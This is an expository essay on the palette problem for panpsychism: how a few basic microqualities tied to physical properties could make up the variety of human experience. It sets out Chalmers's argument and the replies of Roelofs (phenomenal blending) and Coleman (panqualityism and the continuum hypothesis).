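# The palette problem: how a few basic qualities could make up all of experience

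## What the palette problem is and why it arises

The palette problem is a difficulty for panpsychism, the view that basic physical entities, such as electrons and quarks, have very simple conscious experiences. Many panpsychists hold that human experience comes from these simple experiences. But physicists recognise only a handful of basic properties, and on a leading version of panpsychism that leaves only a handful of basic qualities of experience. People, however, experience an enormous variety of colours, smells, itches, chords and moods. David Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism* (2016), named the difficulty after the painter's palette, since a handful of paints seems too few to produce so varied a picture.

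The palette problem arises for a version of panpsychism that combines two claims. The first is about what matter is. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on panpsychism (Goff, Seager and Allen-Hermanson, 2022) notes that physicists describe an electron by what it does, such as repelling other electrons, attracting positrons and exerting a gravitational pull. Philosophers call what a physical property is in itself, as opposed to what it does, its "quiddity". For example, physicists know mass as whatever makes a body resist acceleration and attract other masses, and the quiddity of mass is whatever property plays this role. Russellian panpsychism, named after Bertrand Russell's work in the 1920s, adds that quiddities are themselves qualities of experience.

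Some philosophers deny that there are quiddities and hold that a full account of how the electron behaves leaves nothing out. Their critics reply that this view leads to a regress. We understand flammability only because we know what burning is. If burning is also only a tendency to bring about something else, we have to understand that further thing first, and so on without end.

The other claim, held by constitutive panpsychists, is that a person's experience consists in the experiences of the person's smallest parts and the relations among them, with no extra laws of nature. The main alternative is strong emergence, the view that a new experience arises by a special law when the parts come together.

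Chalmers favours combining the two claims because of mental causation. Suppose that physical causes are enough to explain why a hand jerks back from a stove. The pain can then make a difference only if it is among those causes. On the Russellian claim, simple experiences are among them because they play the role of mass or charge. On the constitutive claim, the pain consists in such experiences, so it also helps cause the movement. Panpsychists who drop either claim have much the same trouble with causation as dualists, who hold that mind and matter are distinct. Dropping one is therefore an easy way out of the palette problem, but it gives up something that made panpsychism attractive to begin with.

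### From a few properties to a few qualities

A microquality is a quality belonging to a basic physical entity, and a macroquality is one found in the experience of humans or animals, such as what it is like to see red. There are few basic physical properties. Philip Woodward, in *The Selection Problem for Constitutive Panpsychism*, lists mass, charge, spin and perhaps others. Each property has one quiddity, and each quiddity is a microquality, so there are only a few microqualities. If our experience consists in the experiences of our smallest parts, these few have to make up every macroquality. The problem is that macroqualities look far too diverse for that. Chalmers turns these steps into an argument that constitutive Russellian panpsychism is false.

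One could resist the step from properties to quiddities by suggesting that mass has one quiddity in one electron and a different quiddity in another. Chalmers allows this suggestion but sees a drawback: the apparent simplicity of physics would then hide a vast number of basic properties and laws that happen to fit together in a way that looks simple. Woodward gives two further reasons for keeping the number of basic properties small, neither of which depends on the Russellian claim. The first is economy. The second is that particles of the same kind are interchangeable, since an organism with one up-quark swapped for another goes on functioning as before, both mentally and physically. This rules out a view on which some up-quarks have a shade of red as their inner nature and others have the sound of middle C.

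The few basic qualities are better pictured as scales, along each of which a quality can vary, than as fixed tints. Mass comes in degrees, and presumably its quiddity does too. Chalmers spoke of a whole space of microqualities for each basic physical property in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). This variation gives the panpsychist more to work with, but perhaps not much more, because changing a quality's degree does not obviously make it a different sort of quality.

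The last step, that the macroqualities are too diverse, is probably the weakest. Chalmers calls the case for it intuitive and inconclusive. Physicists found a small set of properties behind the variety of the physical world, and a small set of deep qualities might likewise lie behind the variety of experience.

But panpsychists can hardly leave the matter there. Many of them reject physicalism, the view that the physical facts are all the facts there are, because it leaves an explanatory gap. We can know everything about the neurons and still not see why there should be any experience. Luke Roelofs (2020) concludes that explanations of our consciousness in terms of simpler consciousness have to do better than physicalist ones. In *Mental Chemistry: Combination for Panpsychists* (2012), Sam Coleman calls an unexplained gap between small experiences and large ones "fatal to panpsychism", which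 would lose its advantage over physicalism.

### Its place among the combination problems

The palette problem is part of the combination problem, which is how many small experiences could add up to one of ours. Philosophers have used the name "combination problem" since Seager (1995). Chalmers divides the combination problem into three, based on three aspects of any experience. An experience has a subject, so the first problem is how small subjects could form a large one. It has a quality, so the second is how microqualities could form macroqualities, and the palette problem is the most pressing version of this second problem. It also has a structure, such as the layout of the visual field, and the third problem is that this layout looks quite unlike the layout of the brain.

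The palette problem is easy to confuse with two related problems. The subject-summing problem is that any number of small subjects could apparently exist without forming a larger one, whereas the palette problem concerns which qualities a larger subject could experience if there were one. The grain problem is that a patch of red seems smooth although billions of separate events underlie it, whereas the palette problem is how there can be red at all, given those ingredients.

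A solution to one combination problem need not help with another. Goff has suggested that a special relation, "phenomenal bonding", joins small subjects into a large one. Chalmers points out that if the relation merely makes the small experiences occur together, the new subject will have the same limited palette as its parts.

The palette problem is not unique to panpsychism. According to Roelofs (2014), in *Phenomenal Blending and the Palette Problem*, it faces any view on which the mental and the physical correspond point for point and part for part. Angela Mendelovici goes further in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, counting the appearance of new ranges of qualities among the problems that every theory of mind faces. This may reassure panpsychists, but it does not solve the problem.

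### Lockwood's sunset and the history of the name

Michael Lockwood's *The Grain Problem* (1993) made the comparison with paint before the palette problem had its name. Lockwood defended a view descended from Russell's, on which introspection acquaints us with what some brain events are like in themselves, but he also raised the difficulty against it. Neither a neuron in the auditory cortex nor its firing differs in quality from its counterpart in the visual cortex, yet a sound and a flash are utterly different to experience. Particle physics makes the difficulty worse. Lockwood's example was superstring theory, in which everything consists of minute vibrating loops. He found it as hard to believe that combinations of these vibrations could produce the qualities we know as that an artist could paint a Turner sunset using only black and white paint.

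Lockwood also saw, following the philosopher John Foster, that adding more basic qualities to the palette creates another difficulty. Suppose the particles in the visual cortex have some "embryonic colour". Particles are broadly interchangeable, so the same ones could contribute to the smell of coffee, and we would then have to explain why the smell has no colour.

Chalmers came close to the problem in 1996, in the passage that assigns a space of microqualities to each physical property. His worry there was mostly about grain, because a sum of microscopic experiences ought to be a "jagged" collection, but our experiences are smooth. In 2011 Barry Dainton discussed the palette problem under the name "derivation problem". The following year, on 20 July, Chalmers gave the opening talk at *Panpsychism on the Reef*, a workshop on Lady Elliot Island in Australia that had Lockwood's chapter on its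 reading list. The 2016 paper grew out of that talk. A draft circulated before publication, and Roelofs took the name "palette problem" from it in 2014.

### Four questions in one

Coleman (2016), in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, argues that the word "combine" covers several questions. The palette problem, as Chalmers frames it, is the numerical question of how a few microqualities yield a great many macroqualities. Coleman thinks this question is pressing only because microqualities are tied to physics by the assumption of one quiddity per physical property. Without that assumption, a panpsychist could suppose that there are as many microqualities as anyone could want.

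Another difficulty is production, or how the qualities of separate things combine at all. Chalmers finds it plausible that someone aware of some redness and some whiteness at the same location is thereby aware of pink. But the microqualities belong to different particles. A red ball beside a white ball does not produce anything pink, and it is unclear why two adjacent particles with different qualities should produce a blended quality.

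Contamination arises even when the qualities share a location. Coleman takes the idea from the Roman poet Lucretius, who advised perfume-makers to start with an odourless oil, because an oil with its own smell would spoil the scent. If a whole consists in its ingredients, they have to persist in it, and their qualities ought to show. Yet pink is neither red nor white. If red and white persisted, one might expect a red patch next to a white patch, which looks pink from across the room but is not pink. The ingredients might instead lose their qualities on meeting and take on a new one, but Lucretius asked of qualities lost in this way "what was the point of giving them in the first place". Such a change would also be one thing causing another to replace it, whereas constitutive panpsychists need the ingredients to make up the result while they are still there.

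The remaining problem is incommensurability, the apparent lack of anything in common between some qualities. Red and white are at least both colours, but Coleman asks what single set of ingredients could be rearranged to make the smell of roses, an orgasm and the sight of a blue sky. Foster had earlier asked how particles of pain, arranged differently, could yield a visual experience or a surge of anger. Breaking the tie to physics does not solve this problem, because however many microqualities there were, they would still have to show up in whatever they composed, and some would seem too unlike the product to do so.

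### Why number is the easy part

A simple calculation can illustrate how many macroqualities a few microqualities might produce, leaving aside the rest of the problem. It rests on the large assumption that every different tally of ingredients gives a different macroquality. Say there are three microqualities, A, B and C, and that particles combine in groups of ten. Ten As make one tally, nine As and a B make another, and order is irrelevant. For k microqualities in groups of n, the number of tallies is (n + k − 1)! / (n! (k − 1)!). Three microqualities in groups of ten give 66 results, and five in groups of twenty give 10,626. A thousand particles make up only a minute speck of brain, but groups of that size give 501,501 results even with only three microqualities.

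So a small stock can yield a huge number of results if the assumption holds, but the assumption is in dispute. It presupposes that separate qualities combine, that they do so without spoiling the product, and that every new proportion yields a new quality. It also puts no limit on how different the results can be from one another. Ten dabs of paint, each black or white, can be mixed in eleven proportions, and a million dabs in 1,000,001, but every mixture is a grey, if we count black and white as the extremes. Lockwood also noticed that the two paints offer infinitely many shades of grey but never a red or a yellow. An answer to the palette problem has to explain how we get from greys to yellow, and counting combinations does not explain that.

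### The main answers

The answers reject different steps of the argument. On the small-palette view, a few microqualities generate every macroquality. Roelofs defends this by treating familiar qualities as blends of unknown ones. Coleman defends a related view, in which the basic qualities exist without any subject to experience them and all qualities lie on one continuum. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* also describes a more extreme idea from Keith Turausky, that a single basic quality might contain all the others, somewhat as white light contains the colours.

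A large palette has many microqualities. Patrick Lewtas, for instance, supposes one for every basic quality in human experience. No quality then has to turn into a different one, but the Russellian account of causation becomes harder to maintain, because physics has only a few roles to fill and most of the microqualities seem to be left without one.

Other responses do not rely on the particles alone. Those who accept strong emergence can say that a law of nature supplies whatever qualities the parts lack. Goff's *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?* proposes a "hybrid cosmopsychism". Cosmopsychism is the view that the basic conscious entity is the universe as a whole. Chalmers thinks small palettes are perhaps the approach most worth exploring for the problem of quality, but admits that it is far from obvious that a suitable set of microqualities exists.

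## Roelofs: familiar qualities as blends of unknown ones

Luke Roelofs's defence of a small palette relies on the idea that qualities of experience can blend. Roelofs defines phenomenal blending as having one quality simply by having two or more others in the right relation. The others are the ingredients, and the quality they make up is the resultant. If pink is a blend of red and white, someone can experience pink just by experiencing red and white in the right relation.

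The ingredients persist, as constitutive panpsychism requires, so the person still experiences red and white as well as pink. The pink is real too, because in experience there is no difference between how things are and how they appear. The link also has to be intelligible, so that someone who fully understood red, white and their relation could work out that pink would result. A law of nature that made pink always accompany red and white would not be enough, since that would be strong emergence.

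On the small-palette hypothesis, the simplest conscious parts of the brain experience a few basic qualities, and larger parts experience blends of them. The brain's structure determines which blends a person can have. For instance, it allows redness and whiteness to blend at a point in the visual field, but not loudness and whiteness.

A blend is "discernible" if its ingredients do not stand out but a person can find them with effort and training. It is "seamless" if the person cannot pick them out. The small-palette hypothesis needs seamless blends, since nobody can find the qualities of electrons in the look of a tomato, however hard they try.

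### Do any familiar qualities blend?

Roelofs looks for cases in which people know the ingredients separately and can see that they account for the result. Colours are the usual example. Pink looks like red and white together, and orange looks both reddish and yellowish. Roelofs argues that pink things look red and white all over at once, and that this sounds impossible only because "looks red" usually means looking red and no other colour.

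Mixing red and white paint makes pink, but this doesn't show that the experience of pink is a blend of experiences of red and white. The mixture reflects light that makes people see pink, and it would do so even if the experience of pink were simple. Similarly, a computer screen produces yellow with tiny red and green lights, yet the yellow looks neither reddish nor greenish. The lights combine in their effect on the eye, before there is any experience, so experiences of red and green never mix. Evidence that the experience of pink is a blend has to come from how pink looks.

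Flavour is a doubtful example of seamless blending, because with practice a coffee drinker can attend first to the bitterness and then to the aroma. Roelofs therefore counts it as a discernible blend at best. Psychologists call this kind of combination "fusion". They contrast it with "synthesis", in which two stimuli lose their individual qualities and produce a new sensation, and they often describe mixed colours and mixed smells this way. Synthesis sounds more like seamless blending, but these terms mostly describe how stimuli combine, and the new sensation might itself be simple.

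The colour cases are awkward too, because people can find the red in orange, and to that extent orange is not seamless. In the doctoral thesis *Combining Minds*, Roelofs (2015) loosened the requirement. Roelofs counts orange as a single quality because it does not by itself give people two things to attend to, and someone who had never seen red and yellow separately could not find them in it. That seems fair, but it leaves a problem with evidence, because we most readily believe in a blend when we can find its ingredients, and the small-palette hypothesis is about blends whose ingredients we cannot find.

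### Pain and trained tasters

Pain is Roelofs's example of a blend of two sorts of experience. It has a sensory side, by which we can tell where it is and whether it burns or stings, and an affective side, which makes it unpleasant. Brain damage can apparently separate the two, although they seem inseparable. *Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion* (Ploner, Freund and Schnitzler, 1999) describes a 57-year-old man who had had a stroke in an area of the right side of the brain that processes touch. When the researchers stimulated his skin with a laser, he felt the affective component of pain without the sensory one. According to a review, *Opioid and Cannabinoid Systems in Pain*, patients with damage of this kind could not locate the sensation or say whether it was hot, cold, burning or stinging. They felt only something "clearly unpleasant" coming vaguely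 from the limb.

The reverse condition is pain asymbolia. Klein and Duval recount the philosopher Nikola Grahek's argument that people with asymbolia feel pain, and recognise it as pain, but have no motivation to protect themselves from it. The evidence here is less clear. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* discusses six stroke patients in whom researchers had linked asymbolia to damage in the insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain. The damage often extended into neighbouring areas, and no later study had reproduced the finding. *Pain suffering and the self* describes asymbolia as a sense of detachment from one's pain, and a person could presumably feel detached from an experience that still had all its ingredients.

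Even a clean separation in both directions would show only that two brain systems contribute to pain and that each can work without the other, not that ordinary pain contains both of the resulting feelings. The stroke patient's vague unpleasantness may have been an ingredient of his pains all along, or it may be a different feeling that his damaged brain now produces instead.

Roelofs argues that qualities often seem simple until people learn to find their parts. This is a reply to the objection that red, unlike pink, is visibly simple. In an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a guitar chord sounds like one thing to an untrained listener but like several notes to someone who has become familiar with the individual notes. Roelofs also cites an experiment by Bingham and colleagues (1990) in which untrained people tasting mixtures of sugar and maltol, a flavouring that smells of caramel,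 often mistook the smell for extra sweetness, while trained people did not. In later research, however, even chefs and wine experts seemed unable to discount the influence of smell on taste.

When training works, it may reveal notes that were in the experience from the beginning, or it may replace the old experience with a new one with separate notes. Dennett's chord is an example of blending only if the notes were there from the beginning. But Roelofs does not need to prove that they were. The objector claims to know that red is simple because it seems simple, but the chord also seemed simple, and nobody can now be certain that it was.

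### James and the taste of lemonade

The American psychologist and philosopher William James thought that experiences never blend. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he complained that his students took the taste of lemonade to be the taste of lemon plus the taste of sugar. He thought they were confusing the drink with the experience. The drink contains lemon and sugar, but James held that the tastes of lemon and sugar are "absent utterly" from the taste of lemonade.

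James was right that mixing ingredients in a drink does not prove that the experience of tasting it is also a mixture. But he also concluded that the experience contains no sourness, and Roelofs finds no good argument for this. James may have been relying on his general view that nothing really combines. He thought that water, for example, is just the same old atoms in new positions, where they affect our senses differently. Chalmers points out that most philosophers reject this view, so it is a weak objection to panpsychism.

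Alternatively, James may have reasoned that someone drinking lemonade is not experiencing the sourness of lemon, so the sourness must be absent from the experience. Roelofs replies that "experiencing sourness" can mean either that sourness is the whole of one's taste experience or that it is at least a part, just as "enough water to fill this cup" can mean either exactly a cupful or at least a cupful. If James meant that sourness is not the whole experience, he was right, but the sourness could still be part of it. If he meant that it is not even a part, he was assuming what he needed to prove.

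Pierfrancesco Basile has drawn a subtler argument from James. How a quality feels is essential to it, so if sugar makes the sourness feel even slightly different, the sourness in lemonade is no longer the quality we taste in a lemon. Roelofs replies that lemonade might then contain a close counterpart of the lemon's sourness, which is near enough to what the students meant. This saves blending, but if ingredients change when combined, knowing what each is like by itself may not be enough to work out the blend. Each new setting could also bring its own variant of every basic quality, which would enlarge the palette.

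### Ingredients that nobody can imagine

Even if red and white make pink, they will not make a headache. Colin McGinn described this problem of incommensurability in 2006, writing that "you cannot get pains from experiences of colours", or emotions from thoughts. Roelofs agrees that no small set of familiar qualities could produce all the rest, but sees no reason why the basic ingredients should be familiar. They may be "alien" qualities, which we cannot imagine.

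Suppose that redness is a blend of two alien qualities, AQ1 and AQ2. We already accept that people cannot imagine some qualities they have never experienced. A person born without a sense of smell cannot imagine the smell of coffee, and none of us can imagine what a bat experiences through sonar. But AQ1 and AQ2 have to be unimaginable in a different way. Ingredients persist in a blend, so someone looking at a tomato is experiencing both qualities. They can even imagine both together, simply by imagining red, but they cannot imagine AQ1 without AQ2.

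Roelofs calls this "unimaginability by surplus", as opposed to "unimaginability by lack". The everyday example is someone with a terror of spiders who tries to imagine how a tarantula looks to a friend who finds it adorable. They can imagine a spider and can imagine finding something adorable, but every spider they imagine brings fear with it, which spoils the attempt. The right experiences might cure them of this, but Roelofs thinks we could separate AQ1 from AQ2 only after a profound transformation, perhaps one that reorganised the body.

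Alien ingredients could also explain why some qualities seem to have nothing in common. If redness consists of AQ1 and AQ2, and the taste of mint consists of AQ2 and a third alien quality, AQ3, then red and mint share an ingredient. Nobody would notice, because nobody has experienced AQ2 by itself and learned to recognise it. Some likenesses between qualities are easy to name, such as the unpleasantness of pain and itch. We sense others but can't explain them, such as the likeness between redness and warmth. Roelofs suggests that there may be others we miss altogether.

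This answers McGinn, because pains would no longer have to come from colours if both came from something else. But nobody can tell from the labels "AQ1" and "AQ2" why the result should be red and not green or sour. Roelofs admits that, without further detail, the hypothesis is only that an explanation exists in principle. The defence is that a theory can make sense even if nobody can picture it, and that anyone who thinks experience is irreducibly subjective already accepts a vast range of experiences they cannot imagine.

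### Blending by default

The hypothesis also needs an account of the "right relation" for blending. Red and white plausibly make pink when they are at the same point in the visual field, but not when they are at different points. Smells and moods, which tell us little about where things are, tend to merge. Roelofs proposes that qualities blend by default, whenever someone experiences them together and cannot separate them. To keep them separate, the mind has to assign them to different objects or otherwise stop them from affecting each other, as it does when we imagine a friend's anger without getting angry ourselves.

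This would explain why the qualities of particles blend in us. The brain cannot keep track of trillions of tiny events in its own cells, so it cannot keep their qualities apart. Roelofs compares this to a room of a trillion people, where every voice adds to the roar but no single voice is audible. A possible counterexample is a noisy bar, where a person walking in hears that there are many sounds but cannot single any of them out. Roelofs replies that this is only because the sounds are brief and about equally noticeable, and that the person can usually pick one out if it lasts more than a few moments.

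A more serious difficulty is how the blend is produced. In all the examples, from pink to pain, one person has both ingredients, whereas microqualities belong to different particles. Roelofs's thesis offers two ways round this. A person might share all the experiences of their smallest parts, so that the blending happens within one mind. Or the parts alone might experience the ingredients, while the person experiences only the blend. Roelofs is uncertain whether I would experience pink if one part of me experienced red and another experienced white, but finds no decisive reason against it. Sharing avoids this question but brings back the subject-summing problem because, as Chalmers points out, we can easily conceive of the small subjects without the sharing.

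### Could the ingredients exist without the blend?

Chalmers raises a similar objection to blending itself. He considers a version of the view on which brain processes turn microqualities into macroqualities by "confusing" and "refracting" them. Confusion merges many qualities into one, and refraction makes activity in one part of the brain appear as two separate elements of experience. Chalmers objects that we can conceive of all the microqualities and all the physical workings of the brain without the macroqualities. If so, the microqualities and the brain's workings do not make the macroqualities intelligible, and Roelofs would need a necessary connection between them that reasoning could not uncover. Panpsychists who reject physicalism because of its explanatory gap would find such a connection hard to accept.

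But it is doubtful how well we can conceive of microqualities. Chalmers adapts the thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, by supposing that she also learns what it is like to be a quark or a photon. He finds the argument that she still could not work out what it is like to see red highly inconclusive, because we know so little about what such experiences would be like, and Mary might see the connection once she had them. Roelofs (2020), in *Consciousness, Revelation, and Confusion*, relies on much the same point. If we could grasp the microqualities, we could in principle see that they make up our experience when properly arranged. Physicalists cannot easily use this reply, because they usually hold that we already understand what physical properties are.

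The gap is harder to dismiss for blending by default. A brain's inability to separate two qualities is a fact about how it handles information. It is unclear why this should give the person a third quality rather than two qualities that they cannot tell apart. The 2020 paper treats why experiences should combine in this way as a further question and does not try to answer it.

### Why we would not notice the ingredients

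Many panpsychists accept "revelation", the idea that having an experience puts us in a position to know its nature. They rely on it when they argue that facts about neurons leave experience unexplained. But if we know the nature of red in this way, it seems we should know about its ingredients.

Roelofs replies that the ingredients are present in our experience but "confused", a term that goes back to Leibniz, who compared such experiences to the many small sounds of water in the roar of the sea. Two experiences are confused for someone who cannot attend to one without attending to the other. The brain may respond to whether a neuron fires, but as far as we know it does not respond to what individual ions do, so experiences at that level would be confused for us. Because we cannot find the parts, we mistakenly conclude that there are none. Knowing the nature of red would not correct the mistake,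 because we would also need to know the natures of the ingredients. Similarly, someone who understood squares but not triangles could not know that a square divides into four right-angled triangles.

This reply does not help when we compare two qualities we know. Goff maintains that the experiences of red and mint have nothing in common, but on a small palette they apparently ought to share something. In 2014 Roelofs could say that we miss the likeness. The 2020 paper takes the stricter view that, because we experience red and mint distinctly, we should be able in principle to discover any likeness between them if revelation is true.

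Roelofs suggests that red and mint may be different aspects of the same microexperiences, somewhat as the north and south poles of a magnet arise from the same particles. This could account for a few pairs of wholly dissimilar qualities. But if there were a hundred such qualities, the microexperiences would need so much internal structure that the palette would no longer be small. Roelofs also suggests that red and mint may be faintly alike, and that ideal scrutiny would reveal this, as it would if Coleman is right that all qualities lie on one continuum. Roelofs does not find this obviously false, but calls it "at least dubitable", and concedes that revelation makes the palette problem worse by pushing panpsychists towards either Coleman's view or a large palette.

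Roelofs originally concluded only that there is no principled objection to a small palette, so philosophers who have other reasons to want one are free to accept it. Roelofs has not proposed a set of ingredients, or said which familiar qualities contain which of them and in what proportions. Roelofs compares this to atomism, which philosophers could defend without knowing what kinds of atoms there were, and leaves the details to neuroscience and the experimental study of perception. Researchers could compare the similarities among experiences with the similarities among brain states, and perhaps one day alter brains to see which qualities change. Chemists could split water into hydrogen and oxygen and weigh each, but if AQ1 and AQ2 are as hard to separate as Roelofs thinks, researchers would have to infer them from patterns of similarity alone. Many different sets of ingredients might fit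 the same pattern.

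## Coleman: qualities without subjects, on one continuum

Roelofs has to explain how qualities blend when they belong to many small subjects. Sam Coleman's view, panqualityism, has no such subjects. It holds that matter consists of qualities that exist whether or not anyone is aware of them. An electron might have a quality something like redness, but nothing would experience that redness, not even the electron. Rosenberg (2023) writes in *First-Order Representationalist Panqualityism* that panpsychists give basic entities experiential properties, whereas panqualityists give them experienceable ones.

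In *Neuro-Cosmology*, Coleman (2015) argues for this sort of view from the claims that the mind is the brain and that the qualities we experience are irreducible. Brains consist of the same matter as everything else, so matter elsewhere presumably has irreducible qualities too. But Coleman sees no reason to posit subjects there as well. Each subject has its own point of view, closed to all others, so a collection of small subjects would not form a single mind. Qualities are not closed off from each other in this way.

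Panqualityists therefore have two separate tasks, to explain how the qualities of particles combine into redness as we know it and to explain how anyone becomes aware of the result. The palette problem is part of the first task. An account of awareness can do little to solve it, because Coleman thinks awareness only picks out qualities that are already there.

### Can a quality exist unexperienced?

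In *Mental Chemistry*, Coleman defends the idea of unexperienced qualities, which many philosophers find incoherent. A pain that nobody feels, for instance, seems to be no pain at all. Coleman gives the example of a red London bus in its garage at night. We ordinarily think the bus is still red, in just the way it looked during the day, although nobody sees it. Another example is a sleeper woken by a pain, which apparently had to exist before the sleeper could feel it.

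Neither example settles the matter. The redness of the bus may be only a tendency to look red to people, and a nerve signal may wake the sleeper just before the pain starts. Coleman also has a more general argument, adapted from John Foster. Awareness is a relation between someone and something, so there has to be something they are aware of. A quality that consisted only in someone's awareness of it could not be the thing they are aware of. One could reply that feeling pain is a way of feeling, not a relation to anything. Coleman thinks panpsychists cannot say this, because they need qualities to be real properties that particles have.

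### Joining the qualities of separate particles

If we grant that there are unexperienced qualities, we must first explain how the redness of one particle could combine with the whiteness of another. Coleman's answer relies on quantum entanglement, in which two particles have a joint state that we cannot break down into a separate state for each. He suggests that if a red particle and a white particle became entangled, we could no longer take a "reading" of the red or the white alone. The pair would have both qualities jointly, and we might reasonably call it pink.

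Coleman says that entanglement may be necessary for qualities to combine but is not sufficient. All the particles in the universe may be entangled, since they probably have a common origin, and if entanglement were sufficient, the whole universe would then have only one quality. Some further physical process must therefore determine which qualities blend. Coleman does not identify this process, but he sees modest progress in replacing the puzzle of how qualities could ever combine with the question of which physical process corresponds to their combining.

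Entanglement concerns measurable properties, such as spin, and physicists can describe it without mentioning qualities. But if qualities are what physical properties are in themselves, then when a pair of electrons has a spin state that neither electron has alone, the quality underlying spin might also belong to the pair. Each electron keeps its own mass and charge, however, so the qualities underlying those would apparently stay separate. And even if several qualities did belong to the pair, that alone would not blend them into a new quality in the way that mixing red and white paint makes pink.

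It is also unclear whether the brain has the right kind of entanglement. Chalmers doubts that entanglement in the brain is stable enough, though he is discussing a related proposal, on which a whole entangled brain system is the conscious subject. He adds that on some interpretations of quantum mechanics the whole universe is entangled, and on others nothing is. If nothing is entangled, Coleman's condition for blending is never met. If everything is entangled, the condition is always met, and only the unknown further process can explain why some qualities blend and others do not.

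### How red and white survive in pink

Coleman also has to explain how red and white can still be present in something that is neither red nor white. He suggests that they survive as contributions, as forces do when several act at once. Suppose one rope pulls a crate north with 3 newtons and another pulls it east with 4. The crate responds as if to a single pull of √(3² + 4²) = 5 newtons, in a direction between the two. Neither pull is visible on its own, but each contributes to the result. Coleman thinks red and white contribute to pink in a similar way, and that the red must still be there because the pink would go if we could remove it.

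But that last step doesn't follow. Constitutive views require an ingredient, and removing something to see what vanishes doesn't tell us whether it was an ingredient or a cause. Switching off a projector, for example, makes the picture on the screen disappear, although the projector was never part of the picture.

The comparison with forces helps mainly because forces combine by a known rule, so anyone who knows the two pulls can work out the combined pull. In *Mental Chemistry* Coleman says that a combined quality is the "logical product" of its parts, but admits that he does not know the rules by which two qualities produce a different one. His example is roast beef and red wine, whose flavours blend into something distinct from either. This is a fair reason to think that some qualities combine, but someone who had tasted the beef and the wine only separately might not be able to work out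 how they would taste together.

### Small steps from one sense to another

Coleman thinks the real palette problem is incommensurability, the apparent lack of anything in common between, say, blue and the smell of roses. A rule for mixing red and white would not solve it. Physics may have room for more basic qualities, for instance in the vibrations of strings, but adding them would not help either.

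His answer is the continuum hypothesis, which he takes from the philosopher Charles Hartshorne's *The Philosophy and Psychology of Sensation* (1934). We can get from red to yellow through a series of oranges, each barely different from the last. According to the hypothesis, we could also get from tastes to sounds, or from sounds to colours, in equally small steps. The senses would then be regions of one space of qualities, and all differences between qualities would be differences of degree.

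Coleman finds some signs of this in ordinary experience. Taste and smell blend so closely that people have to pinch their noses to separate them. Someone falling asleep may notice a thump that isn't clearly a sound or a feeling, and deep drumming seems to have something of both. Hartshorne argued that a sound can even be more like a colour than like another sound. His example was the note of a fife, a small shrill flute, which he thought was more like the look of silver than like a dull thump. He also drew on synaesthesia, a condition in which people may, for example, see colours when they hear sounds.

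These cases are suggestive, but a sleepy person who can't tell whether they heard or felt a thump may just be unsure, and need not have experienced a quality halfway between sound and touch. The examples also come from senses that already seem close. For tastes and colours, which seem to have nothing in common, Coleman adopts Hartshorne's suggestion that we may lack the sense that would connect them. If we could sense electric fields, as sharks can, we might find a series of qualities leading from colours through electric sensations to tastes.

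### The creature that senses only colours

Coleman supports the hypothesis with a thought experiment about a creature that has our five senses but experiences only colours through them. Touch produces shades of blue, sight shades of red, and smell shades of green. Evolution has removed the shades where these ranges would overlap, to prevent confusion. We can get some idea of this creature's life by thinking of how heat can look red or orange, and then supposing that touching a warm surface produced only the colour and none of the usual feeling.

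Coleman thinks the creature would probably conclude that touch, sight and smell have absolutely different qualities. It would be wrong, since we can see that these qualities are all colours and that purple lies between some of its blues and some of its reds. We may be making the same mistake. A being with a much wider range of qualities might regard all of ours as belonging to a single sense.

Coleman is right that missing intermediates could make related qualities look unrelated. But he may be wrong about what the creature would conclude. Its blues and reds would both vary in brightness, so it might notice that a pale blue and a pale red have something in common. More importantly, we know the creature is mistaken only because Coleman stipulates that all its qualities are colours. We can't assume our own qualities are related in the same way, so the example shows only that we could be mistaken.

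### Does a path show shared ingredients?

Even if small steps lead from every quality to every other, the qualities might not have ingredients in common. A siren can slide from a low note to a high one without a break, but the high note does not contain the low one. Mendelovici makes a similar objection to Roelofs's claim that orange is a blend of red and yellow. Orange may resemble red and yellow only because it is close to them in hue, saturation and brightness. It could lie between them and still have no ingredients.

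Coleman considers a different objection. If colours are like electric sensations, and electric sensations are like tastes, colours should be like tastes, but they are not. He replies that likeness does not carry over in this way even among colours. Red is like orange and orange is like yellow, but red is not much like yellow.

This answers the objection, but a continuum doesn't guarantee a small palette. Suppose one quality consists of ingredients A and B, the next of B and C, and the next of C and D. Each shares an ingredient with its neighbour, but the first and last share none. A longer series could add a new ingredient at every step, and the palette would no longer be small. So the continuum hypothesis gives us a reason not to rule out common ingredients for red and the smell of roses, but we need a further assumption to keep the palette small.

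Coleman hopes a "genius" will one day work out the basic qualities by triangulation from the ones we know. We probably cannot imagine them directly, since they would lie between all our familiar qualities and be present in our experience only as countless traces. He also allows that some familiar qualities may be basic, though he cannot say which.

The rope example shows why triangulation would be difficult. Two pulls determine one result, but infinitely many pairs of pulls could produce a result of 5 newtons. Similarly, suppose we drew all our qualities as points on a flat map, with mixtures lying between their ingredients. The basic qualities could be at the corners of any triangle that encloses the points, so we couldn't work out which triangle was right even from a complete map of how our qualities resemble one another.

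Chalmers therefore seems right that combining qualities is just as hard for panqualityism as for panpsychism. Removing subjects takes away one obstacle, but it does not identify the basic qualities or explain how they combine. Chalmers thinks removing subjects may make the problem of subjects slightly easier, although panqualityists then have to explain how subjects arise from things that are not subjects.

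### Becoming aware of the qualities

For this second task, Coleman turns to the philosopher David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, on which a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about it. Redness in the visual part of a brain is unconscious until another part of the brain produces a thought about it. Coleman proposes that each person has one very large thought at any moment about everything they are experiencing, which is why they experience it all together. My thoughts cannot reach the qualities in your brain, so our experiences are separate. He also suggests that these thoughts have a low "resolution", which could explain why nobody notices the qualities of individual particles.

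Chalmers objects that no such thought could amount to awareness. He argues that we can conceive of creatures with the same qualities in their brains as us, and the same thoughts about those qualities, who are aware of nothing. Coleman calls them "awareness zombies". Chalmers thinks they are conceivable because he holds that awareness has a feel of its own, beyond the qualities we are aware of, and that a state defined by what it does could exist without that feel.

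Coleman denies that awareness has a feel. When he looks at something red and tries to attend to his awareness of it, he finds only the red, just as someone watching television sees the scene but not the camera. He also argues that such a feel would be odd. If it had nothing to do with red, nobody could recognise it as awareness of red. If it included the red, we would experience the red twice, once by itself and once as part of the feel.

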